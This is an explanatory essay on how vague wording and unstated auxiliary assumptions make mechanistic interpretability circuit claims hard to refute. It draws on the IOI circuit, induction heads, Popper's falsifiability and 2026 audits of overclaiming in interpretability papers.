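# How vague wording and auxiliary assumptions protect neural circuit claims from refutation

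## What does a circuit claim say, and what would refute it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, inspect and alter the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. They often explain a behaviour by naming a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. They also give a circuit story, which describes what each part does and how the parts produce the behaviour. Part of the motive is safety, since detecting or correcting dangerous behaviour from inside the network requires true explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports recent calls for claims that are falsifiable, meaning that some possible test result would show them to be wrong.

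### Transformers and causal tests

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to each position up to the current one (how strongly it "attends" there) and uses these weights to combine transformed information from those positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. The numbers that components produce on a given input are called activations. The network turns the final residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable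 next token.

Since components add their outputs to a common stream, a researcher can replace one component's output and let the rest of the network run. An ablation does this to remove the component's information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the usual replacement values: zeros, the component's average activation over some set of prompts, or its activation on a different prompt. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual average. Replacing the output with an average removes less information, because it deletes only what varies across the chosen prompts. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, so it can restore a behaviour as well as destroy it.

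A causal test needs a set of prompts, a set of components S to alter, an intervention, and a metric M that turns the network's output into one number. The researcher runs the network normally on a prompt x and records the metric, runs it again with the activations of S replaced, and subtracts:

effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

The result is an average over the prompts. If ablating a circuit ruins the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it under that test. If ablating everything except the circuit preserves the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient. Faithfulness usually means how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the whole model does.

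### The IOI circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The result is now historical, since the model is tiny by present standards and many later studies trace circuits through finer units than whole heads. It is still a good example because the paper describes its tests in unusual detail and reports where the circuit failed them.

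The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. These figures are specific to those prompts and that scoring method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI.

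The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word and use that signal to reduce the next class's attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. The algorithm is to find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The other four classes help detect duplicates, make the right answer less likely, or act as backups.

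Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by ablating the attention heads outside it and leaving the MLP layers alone. They replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name. With only the circuit's heads working normally, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Later papers quote 87% as the circuit's faithfulness, but Miller and colleagues got very different scores for the same circuit by changing details of the ablation.

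### Components, functions and the algorithm

A paper about a circuit may assert that certain components matter (a component claim), that each of them computes a particular thing (a function claim), or that together they carry out a stated procedure by which the model does the task (an algorithm claim). *S^3martCirc* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search, describes most work in the field as "where-then-what", meaning that researchers first locate components and then interpret them. The 87% bears only on the "where", because it would be the same if the researchers had named and interpreted the heads differently.

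A low faithfulness score would count against the component claim, but a high score is not enough to establish it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half the mechanism. They therefore added a completeness test, in which the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after the same set of heads K is removed from both, whichever K is chosen. There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so they had to sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a search that built up K head by head to maximise the discrepancy found sets for which it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. The component claim therefore failed if it meant "these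 are all the heads the model uses for the task", and Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did not pass the hardest tests. A simpler circuit, without the reserve heads and the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model, so the faithfulness score could not have shown which of the two lists was better.

A listed head that makes no difference would also count against the claim. For each head in the circuit, the researchers looked for some condition under which removing it mattered, and they found one where the logit difference changed by at least 1% of its original value. That threshold is low, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

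The function claim needs evidence of what a head does, as well as evidence that it matters. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the head's weights as if the head were attending perfectly to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the IOI work against a long list of criteria, says that the label "name mover" would be falsified if the head did not preferentially copy names. Other labels have less evidence behind them. The duplicate token heads do attend to earlier copies of a token in random text, but Wang and colleagues call this partial validation and list further checks that they left out for lack of time. The same circuit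 story can therefore include one function claim that has passed a strict test and another that has hardly been tested.

An algorithm claim describes how the steps feed one another, so a good test is to change what one step passes to the next. If S-inhibition heads signal to name movers which name to avoid, then reversing that signal should make the model choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition activations from sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one. If the difference had stayed near 3.55, that would have been strong evidence against the claim.

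The same set of experiments also separated the signal for which name to avoid from the signal for which position to avoid. The position signal had more than twice the weight of the name signal (about 2.3 against 1.0 in the paper's fitted formula). The three-step algorithm doesn't specify which should weigh more. "Remove the names that occur twice" would have fitted just as well if the name signal had weighed more, so neither result could have refuted the algorithm as worded.

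Wang and colleagues also ran a test that was more likely to refute the claim. They added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice before the model has to answer. A model that depends on detecting duplicates should struggle with these prompts, and GPT-2 small did. It preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the model uses duplicate detection. But if the algorithm is read strictly, it has no name left to output, and the model should choose almost at random. It still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. Something else helps it, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

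Even a single assessor can give inconsistent answers about how much all this supports the algorithm claim. Mechanistic Validity gives the IOI work a pass for matching its evidence to an algorithm-level claim, but a table further down the same page records no valid evidence at that level.

### What it takes to be refutable

The idea that a claim should risk refutation in this way comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he starts from all the statements of particular fact that an observer could conceivably report. A theory is falsifiable if it divides these statements into those it permits and those it forbids, and forbids at least one. Popper calls the forbidden statements the theory's "potential falsifiers". All of the theory's empirical content lies in what it forbids, because it asserts nothing about the permitted statements,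 not even that they are true.

In *Science*, a lecture on how science differs from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) describes two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who risks his life to save it. Alfred Adler's psychology could explain both by feelings of inferiority: the first man needed to prove that he dared commit a crime, the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper thought this flexibility, which Adler's admirers saw as a strength, was a weakness because no behaviour could have counted against the theory. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted how much starlight would bend near the sun. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and a clear failure to find the effect would have refuted the theory.

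Whether a claim is falsifiable in this sense does not depend on whether anyone has tested it. Falsifiability also comes in degrees, and a claim that rules out more is more informative. A claim that rules out nothing yet may still be worth having. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Copernicus's sun-centred system at first made no predictions that could have falsified it, and astronomers only later found ways to test it.

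Take one sentence from the IOI paper: "Name Mover Heads output the remaining name". As it stands, it is hard to say which measurement would contradict it. A sharper version might run as follows. On prompts from the 15 IOI templates, ablating the three name mover heads together, with averages from the three-name sentences as replacements, lowers GPT-2 small's mean logit difference by at least half, from 3.56 to 1.78 or less. Now there is a prompt set, an intervention, a metric and a threshold, and a reproducible mean of 2.5 would refute the claim. (Wang and colleagues committed themselves to no such threshold, and "half" is an arbitrary choice.)

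They did, however, knock out the three heads together, and the logit difference fell by 5% because other heads compensated. The sharpened claim is therefore false, and would be false even if its threshold were a tenth instead of a half. The result does not refute the version without a threshold, "Ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference".

Popper described two ways someone could defend the original claim after this result. One is to predict so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail, as soothsayers do. "Name movers contribute to the output" is compatible with a fall of either 5% or 60%. The other is to keep the claim as it is and blame the test, for example by replying that the ablation itself caused other heads to compensate, so the 5% fall is weak evidence about the undisturbed model. The prediction of a large fall did depend on the auxiliary assumption that the other heads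 would behave as before, and its failure shows that the claim or some such assumption is false, but not which (the Duhem–Quine problem). The reply is reasonable here, but it is much easier to make when the claim is also vague, because a claim that name movers merely contribute provides no definite number to test the excuse against.

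## What do phrases such as "contributes to" rule out?

Researchers can soften a claim about a circuit in three ways. A weak verb ("contributes to", "is involved in", "plays a role in") leaves open how much a component does. Words such as "may" and "suggests" express how sure the researcher is. Other phrases limit the claim to part of the behaviour ("in part") or to certain inputs ("on this distribution"). These three kinds of wording differ greatly in how they change which results the claim rules out, though all can sound equally modest.

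### Verbs, certainty and scope

Research on in-context learning offers good examples. In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt, for instance by picking up a task from a few worked examples. One proposed mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

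Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the majority" of in-context learning in large transformers. "Might" expresses their confidence in the proposition and doesn't change what it rules out. If induction heads are the mechanism for the majority, removing them should destroy more than half of the ability, given the usual assumptions about the ablation. A much smaller loss would count against the proposition, however tentatively it was put forward. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, which makes it fairly clear that they used "might" to report confidence rather than to claim mere possibility, which would rule out nothing.

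*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that induction heads "play a role in the formation of function vectors" and that other heads "also contribute". A function vector is a compact encoding of a task that certain heads carry, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without worked examples. A reader could be certain of the paper's conclusion and still not know whether removing the induction heads would change the vector by 1% or by 90%. The evidence was more specific than this wording. The researchers had ranked heads by their causal effect and then checked which of them behaved like induction heads on random repeated tokens. Some did, but several others with fairly large effects did not.

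Limiting a claim's scope makes it rule out less, but readers can often tell how much less. Wang and colleagues wrote that their IOI circuit "completes the bulk of this task", which is compatible with the circuit recovering 60% of the logit difference but not 30%. Restricting the claim to 15 sentence templates also makes it rule out less, since failures on other sentences no longer count against it, but failures on those templates still do.

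A claim becomes hard to refute when its scope has no stated limits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They describe their cases as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate "in certain contexts". Finding a new prompt where a mechanism is absent can't contradict that. But their claims about individual prompts can be tested. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they claimed that the model first arrives at Texas internally and then at Austin. When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have counted against their claim about that prompt.

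Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and report finding features for the planned words in about half of the poems they examined. That is more useful than saying "in some poems". *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity site, recommends stating the fraction of tested cases on which a claim holds.

### Some ablation, some metric, some prompts

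Weak verbs do the most damage, because they can reduce what a claim forbids to almost nothing without showing that they have done so. Most readers will take "head h contributes to behaviour B" to mean that an effect exists:

there is some ablation, some metric and some set of prompts for which removing h changes the score.

The denial of this is a much bigger statement:

for every ablation, every metric and every set of prompts, removing h leaves the score unchanged.

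A single positive result is enough to establish the claim. Refuting it takes a null result (no detectable effect) under every combination of test conditions, and these are endless because someone can always propose another replacement value or sentence template. Each null result must also be trustworthy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that accuracy cannot drop below its floor and is coarse near its ceiling, so it may not change even when the head matters.

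A researcher who predicts a fall of a certain size and does not find it can keep the claim only by blaming an auxiliary assumption, as the Duhem–Quine problem allows, and other people can then check whether that assumption failed. A researcher who wrote "contributes to" doesn't need an excuse, because the "some ablation" the claim refers to could be a different one from the one tested. Auxiliary assumptions also tend to go unstated, which helps the claim survive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found no section devoted to them in any of the ten papers they audited.

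The sharpened claim about the name movers was falsifiable because it specified the ablation, the prompts, the metric and the minimum amount the metric had to fall. *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, another Mechanistic Validity page, gives an example about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small (choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject). The claim is that the MLP at layer 8 is a "primary causal locus" for this ability. The test patches part of that MLP's activation from one sentence into another and counts how often the output changes as the claim predicts. The claim fails unless this score beats a baseline of random vectors by at least 0.10 in at least two of three repetitions, on 200 prompts that the researchers did not use to find the component. They have to commit to all of this before collecting the data.

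That condition makes the claim refutable, but it doesn't test whether the MLP is "primary". An MLP could beat random vectors by 0.12 while three others beat them by 0.40, and the claim would still pass. To test "primary", the condition would also have to compare the MLP with other locations in the network.

The same page lists versions that fail its standard. One is "The circuit is real unless ablation fails". Whenever ablating a component outside the circuit turns out to matter, the researcher can add that component to the circuit and keep the claim.

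"Contribute" is sometimes harmless because the surrounding text makes it specific. Wang and colleagues use it for three heads that "contribute positively to the logit difference", a phrase that summarizes a measurement they have just described. They replaced each head's direct influence on the output with its influence from a sentence with three unrelated names, and the logit difference dropped sharply. The phrase means almost nothing when a summary or another paper's related-work section repeats it without the measurement.

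#### An invented example with 56 tests

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head h contributes to some behaviour, and suppose that it has no effect on it whatsoever. The researcher has 7 ablations available (zeros, averages over three sets of prompts, and values from three sorts of altered prompt), 4 metrics (logit difference, accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the overall change in the output probabilities) and 2 prompt sets. That makes 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 tests. At a 5% false-positive rate, each test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing an effect that is not there. If the tests were independent,

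probability of at least one effect = 1 − 0.95^56 ≈ 0.94

So an irrelevant head would "contribute" about 94% of the time, and on average 2.8 of the 56 tests would falsely show an effect. If the researcher had named one test beforehand, the chance would have been 5%. Fixing just the direction of the effect would reduce the 94% only to about 76%, assuming that false positives are equally likely to be rises and falls and that only falls count.

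The tests would not be independent, since they share a head, a network and many prompts. If they were positively correlated, the probability of at least one false positive would be lower, and if all 56 always agreed, it would be 5%. A researcher can also correct for the number of tests by setting the false-positive rate for each to 0.05/56, or about 0.0009, which keeps that probability at or below 5% however the tests are related.

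Chance is therefore a fixable problem. The harder problem is that every head probably has some effect. Later components read what every head writes, so removing almost any head will change the output a little. With enough prompts, a test will detect that change, and no statistical correction will remove it, because the change is real.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which proposes a way of finding circuits, identified four heads in the first layer of a transformer as candidates for carrying out a small probe task. Setting the outputs of all four to zero cut accuracy on familiar inputs from 84.3% to 15.1%, while zeroing four other heads in that layer as a control left it almost unchanged at 84.7%. But zeroing the control heads also raised accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from 22.1% to 34.0%, and it worsened the model's general prediction loss from 1.706 to 1.802, nearly as much as zeroing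 the candidates did (1.823). If any change on any metric counts as involvement, the control heads are involved too.

The table also raises a problem for claims about single heads. Removing only head 3, one of the four candidates, lowered accuracy on familiar inputs to just 83.1%, the same as removing a randomly chosen set of heads. Perhaps head 3 matters only in combination with the others, but "head 3 contributes to the task" does not distinguish that possibility from head 3 playing no role.

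A component can also have a large effect on a behaviour without explaining much about it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in the language model Llama-3.2-3B and found three attention heads that belonged to all six. One of them gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Heads like this are called attention sinks because they put most of their attention on a token with little content. This head may be involved in addition, one of the six tasks, but knowing that would explain little about how the model adds. *The Neuroscience Lens*, also from Mechanistic Validity, compares such cases to a factory's power line, which production depends on but which doesn't carry out any of the manufacturing steps. A claim that a head serves one task *and not others* rules out more, because it would be refuted if performance on the other tasks also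 fell when the head was disabled.

#### One claim, two metrics

The dispute over induction heads shows how a "contributes to" claim can survive a real test. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top heads of the other. They mainly measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly after ten worked examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt this accuracy about as much as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly.

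They then switched to the metric Olsson and colleagues had used, which measures how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this metric, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

The claim that "induction heads contribute to in-context learning" is compatible with both results, but the claim that they are the key mechanism behind few-shot learning in larger models is not. Yin and Steinhardt present their work as a challenge to the second claim. Olsson and colleagues had stated which of the two meanings of in-context learning they intended and why, so the few-shot result does not refute their hypothesis as they defined it. Readers can tell which claim failed only because Olsson and colleagues fixed the metric.

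### Role labels and verbs that stand in for a mechanism

A label such as "name mover" sounds much bolder than "contributes to" because it appears to state what a head does. Whether the label rules anything out depends on how it was assigned. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* calls the slide from "head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" to the functional claim "head 9.9 is a name mover" the field's most common silent overclaim, but gives no count to support this.

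The claim about the name movers themselves holds up quite well. Wang and colleagues first found heads with a large direct effect on the output, then noticed that these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They guessed that the heads copy whatever they attend to, and named them on that basis. They then tested the guess in two ways, either of which could have contradicted it. The more a head attended to a name, the more it pushed the output towards that name (a correlation above 0.81), and the separate copying test also supported the guess.

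A label that rests only on what makes a component active is riskier. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recall the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that researchers had found to track whether a text was positive or negative. Another team later ablated it, and the network remained almost as good at detecting sentiment. The label described what the neuron responded to, which is not the same as what the network relied on. (One ablation of one neuron is limited evidence, as Leavitt and Morcos themselves say, since a network may hold the same information elsewhere.)

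In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses "filler terms" for words that take the place of a mechanism, indicating that some activity occurs without specifying what it is. Examples are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". Craver considers them harmless when everyone treats them as placeholders for later work, or when a known mechanism can replace them, as with "coding" in DNA. They become a barrier when people forget that they were provisional, because people then feel they understand the mechanism when they don't.

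The name of the IOI circuit's "S-inhibition heads" contains one of these words, "inhibition". The paper specifies that it means lowering attention to the repeated name, so the explanation would lose nothing without the word. A reader can delete "encodes" or "processes" from any other circuit explanation to see whether anything is lost.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) criticise a common practice in their field. An experimenter manipulates a brain circuit, finds that a behaviour changes, and then writes that "circuit X is involved in behaviour Y". In their view, the sentence looks like an explanation but only restates the experimental result. Their list of common filler verbs includes "contributes to", "plays a role in" and "involves", but also "generates", "determines", "produces" and "underlies", so choosing a stronger verb doesn't solve this problem.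 "Head h generates the answer" may well rule out more than "head h contributes to the answer", because finding only a tiny effect would count against it, but it gives no more information about how the head does it.

Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated video-game microprocessor whose workings engineers already knew in full. One method was to disable individual transistors and see what happened to three games. None of the methods came close to recovering the chip's actual design. Even so, the researchers could truthfully have written that a certain transistor was involved in a certain game.

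The best-known version of this complaint in biology is a joke. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) imagines biologists studying a radio by removing its parts one at a time. They name one part the Most Important Component, a rival laboratory finds the Really Important Component, and a switch that determines which of the two matters becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component. Lazebnik's serious criticism is of the language biologists use. Their diagrams put a favourite protein in the middle and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows, and their prose similarly avoids clear predictions. An engineer's diagram follows fixed rules and gives quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so a specific part of it can be shown to be wrong. The same applies to diagrams of neural circuits. An arrow from one group of attention heads to another rules out little unless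 the diagram also gives the effect's sign and approximate size.

### Grading hypotheses from weak to strong

Leavitt and Morcos show how to repair a vague hypothesis by rewriting one several times. Their example is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, such as curves in an image.

Leavitt and Morcos begin with the hypothesis "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" and grade it very weak. "Foundation" is so vague that nobody can say what would be different if the hypothesis were false. The next version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This is falsifiable, but Leavitt and Morcos still call it weak because it gives no baseline for how many such neurons would arise by chance, and because selective neurons could exist even if the network made no use of them.

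The version they grade as average replaces "important" with "necessary to maximise test accuracy" and predicts that ablating single selective neurons will lower that accuracy. This prediction specifies an intervention, a metric and a direction, but no minimum effect, so a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point would satisfy it.

Their strong version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons. If the rival is right, removing those directions should do more harm than removing single neurons. The earlier versions lacked this comparison, which could count against either hypothesis.

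A similar sequence for the IOI task, in invented wording, might start with "Name movers are central to the task," which rules out no definite result. "Some heads attend to the remaining name" could be false, but we would learn little if it were true. "Ablating those heads lowers the logit difference" specifies a metric and a direction. "Ablating them lowers it in proportion to how strongly each attends to the name, and by more than ablating the same number of other late heads" would be unlikely to hold by chance. This last claim may well be false, given how much other heads compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

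Circuit research ranks somewhat higher on this scale than the heatmaps and visualisations that Leavitt and Morcos mainly criticised. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply the same standard and judge that causal and mechanistic work tends to offer hypotheses between weakly and moderately falsifiable. They find that this work lacks a component that behaves as the same unit across inputs, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure.

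### When a hedge is the accurate thing to write

If researchers simply hedged less, their claims would often go even further beyond the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that roughly half of 186 claims could already be read as stronger than their methods support.

Hedges can also be precise. Olsson and colleagues separated "contributes some" from "contributes majority" and graded their evidence for each. For small models made only of attention layers, they rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLP layers, they rated it strong for "some" and medium for "majority". For large models, they rated it medium for both, and the evidence for "majority" was only correlational. These grades let readers see how well the evidence supports each claim. They said they published an inconclusive case because later work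 could build on it and because they wanted reporting such evidence to become normal.

Early research needs loose ideas. Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies by saying that researchers are still looking for the right concepts, as biologists were when descriptive work with microscopes came before theory. They say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every sentence had to state a threshold at that stage, most of the thresholds would be arbitrary.

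Gunawardena (2014), in *Beware the tail that wags the dog*, argues along the same lines for biology, where informal models guide the choice of experiments before there is anything to formalise. The essay's main historical case is Darwin's informal account of natural selection, which needed an enormous span of time. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the cooling of the planet that the Earth was about 100 million years old, far too young for Darwin's account. Kelvin's mathematics may have been correct, but his model left out the heat from radioactivity, then undiscovered. Darwin's account failed a quantitative test because the test relied on a false auxiliary assumption, which shows that making a claim precise enough to refute more easily also makes it easier to refute wrongly.

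This is a good reason to tolerate loose claims for a while, but it does not make an empty claim informative. A reader can distinguish a calibrated hedge from an empty claim by removing the words that only express confidence and examining the rest. The hedge is calibrated if the researcher can name a result, from a test that someone could actually run, that would lead them to withdraw the sentence as worded, and if a randomly chosen component of the same kind would usually produce that result. The claim is empty if no result would lead them to withdraw it, or if it would be true of nearly any head.

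The induction-head hypothesis passes because it still specifies a "majority" when "might" is removed, and most heads are not the mechanism for the majority of anything. "Head h is involved in the task" fails on both counts if no settings are specified.

Even open speculation can rule something out. The IOI circuit includes heads that push against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that these "might help the model 'hedge'" and so avoid a heavy penalty when it is wrong. If so, removing those heads should raise the model's loss on the prompts it gets wrong, and removing other heads at random usually should not. If the loss on those prompts did not change, that would count against the speculation.

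## How well does the wording of published papers match their tests?

In 2026, two groups of researchers published audits comparing the claims in interpretability papers with what the papers' experiments can show. Both groups found claims stronger than the tests supported, but neither audit could detect claims too weak to refute.

In the larger audit, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on circuits, steering and other ways of studying a model's internals. They placed each claim on a three-step scale twice, once for the strongest conclusion its method could support and once for the conclusion as worded. As noted earlier, roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support.

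### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The scale is computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", on which claims at each rung need stronger evidence than claims at the rung below. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at some layer and y be whether the model refuses or complies.

An associational claim asserts that h predicts y:

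p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, can support this claim. But the model may not use the information the probe finds.

An interventional claim asserts that changing h changes y:

p(y | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y)

Here "do" means that someone set the activations to h′ instead of just observing them. Ablation and activation patching can support such claims, usually as averages over a set of prompts.

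A counterfactual claim is about a single case. For example, it might be that the model, after complying with a particular harmful prompt, would have refused if h had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Under the coding instructions (the codebook), this rung also includes claims that a component is necessary and claims that a circuit is the only one for its task.

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
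|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | probes, inspecting attention weights | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | ablation, activation patching | "causally affects", "influences", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

The score for each claim is the number of rungs by which the wording exceeds the method:

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

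A probing result reported as "the model encodes X" has a gap of 2 between its wording and its test, while an activation patching result reported as "the circuit for X" has a gap of 1.

### How many claims exceed their method

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%) had a gap. In 76 cases the gap was one rung, typically because a paper described patching results with a verb such as "performs". In the other 23 it was two rungs. The 16 circuit-discovery papers had the highest rate of the five types in the sample. On average, 64% of the claims in a circuit-discovery paper were worded more strongly than their method supports, compared with 35% in papers about applied or production work.

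Part of that difference may come from the papers' subjects, since it is easier to stay within the evidence when a paper doesn't try to explain a circuit. The two papers that Joshi and colleagues name as models of good calibration both mostly report how well a method performed ("probes fail to generalise"), not what happens inside the network.

A gap between wording and tests also doesn't mean the finding is wrong. One paper in the sample, which Joshi and colleagues leave anonymous, described itself as "fully reverse-engineering" a learned algorithm on the basis of ablations and an analysis of the weights. Several groups have since replicated its findings.

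Overstatement was about as common in abstracts (53.3% of claims) as elsewhere (52.9%), though only 51 claims came from outside an abstract. Research on other fields has found a difference between sections. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of each article's main claim in eight journals, none of them devoted to machine learning. In six of the eight, the claim was stated least strongly in the discussion section.

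These results may be compatible, because Joshi and colleagues ignored hedges when they coded the strength of a claim. They put both "may encode" and "encodes" on the third rung, so a paper that says "encodes" in its abstract and "may encode" in its discussion would have the same gap in both places.

### How firm the figure is

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the original coding under human oversight. When the team checked 43 of the claims against the papers, 16% needed corrections, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

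Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified all 186 claims using the same codebook. Joshi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, which the models met for the methods (0.66) but not for the wording (0.56). All seven models chose the same rung for the wording of only about a third of the claims. Because the models were trained on overlapping text, including interpretability papers, they could also agree on a wrong answer.

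The share of claims found to have a gap depends heavily on which model coded them. DeepSeek V3 coded 34.4% of claims as having a gap, and Mistral Large 65.6%. Opus 4.5, using a single fixed prompt, coded 41.9%, almost 12 percentage points below its original result. The interval of 44% to 63% accounts for chance in which papers were sampled but not for disagreement between coders, and three of the seven reruns fell clearly outside it.

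In a conservative recoding, Joshi and colleagues stopped counting a gap in 12 claims where it rested only on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, which lowered the rate to 47.0%. They call 47% to 54% the robust conclusion, but given the reruns, "between a third and two thirds" would be safer.

The paper also classifies "encodes", a common verb in the field, inconsistently. Its codebook puts the verb on the third rung, but its checklist for researchers uses "X encodes Y" as the example of an associational claim, which belongs on the first. If someone trains a probe and reports that a layer "encodes" whether a noun is plural, the report therefore overstates the result by two rungs under the codebook but not at all under the checklist.

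A deeper problem is that most of the gaps cross the boundary between the second and third rungs, which may be unclear in transformers. Nobody can see what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a transformer on the same prompt with one activation changed, which looks like a direct answer to a counterfactual question. Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also needs a model specifying what stays fixed, but they leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. They also say in their appendix that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is not a mismatch between rungs, yet it counts as one in the codebook. The problem with that step is that the evidence leaves other circuits possible. Calling something "the circuit" without ruling out the others is still an overstatement, but of a different kind, so the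 scores mix at least two kinds.

### Whether papers test their assumptions

Lin and Liu use the term "identification assumptions" for the auxiliary assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from a test. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric captures the property of interest. If any of these is false, a real change in the output may not support the claim about the circuit.

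None of the ten papers coded had a falsifiability test. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis, which examines how far a conclusion would change if an assumption failed, and the other seven had none. Five papers presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. The remaining two stated the assumptions separately, and both were mainly about how such scores can mislead.

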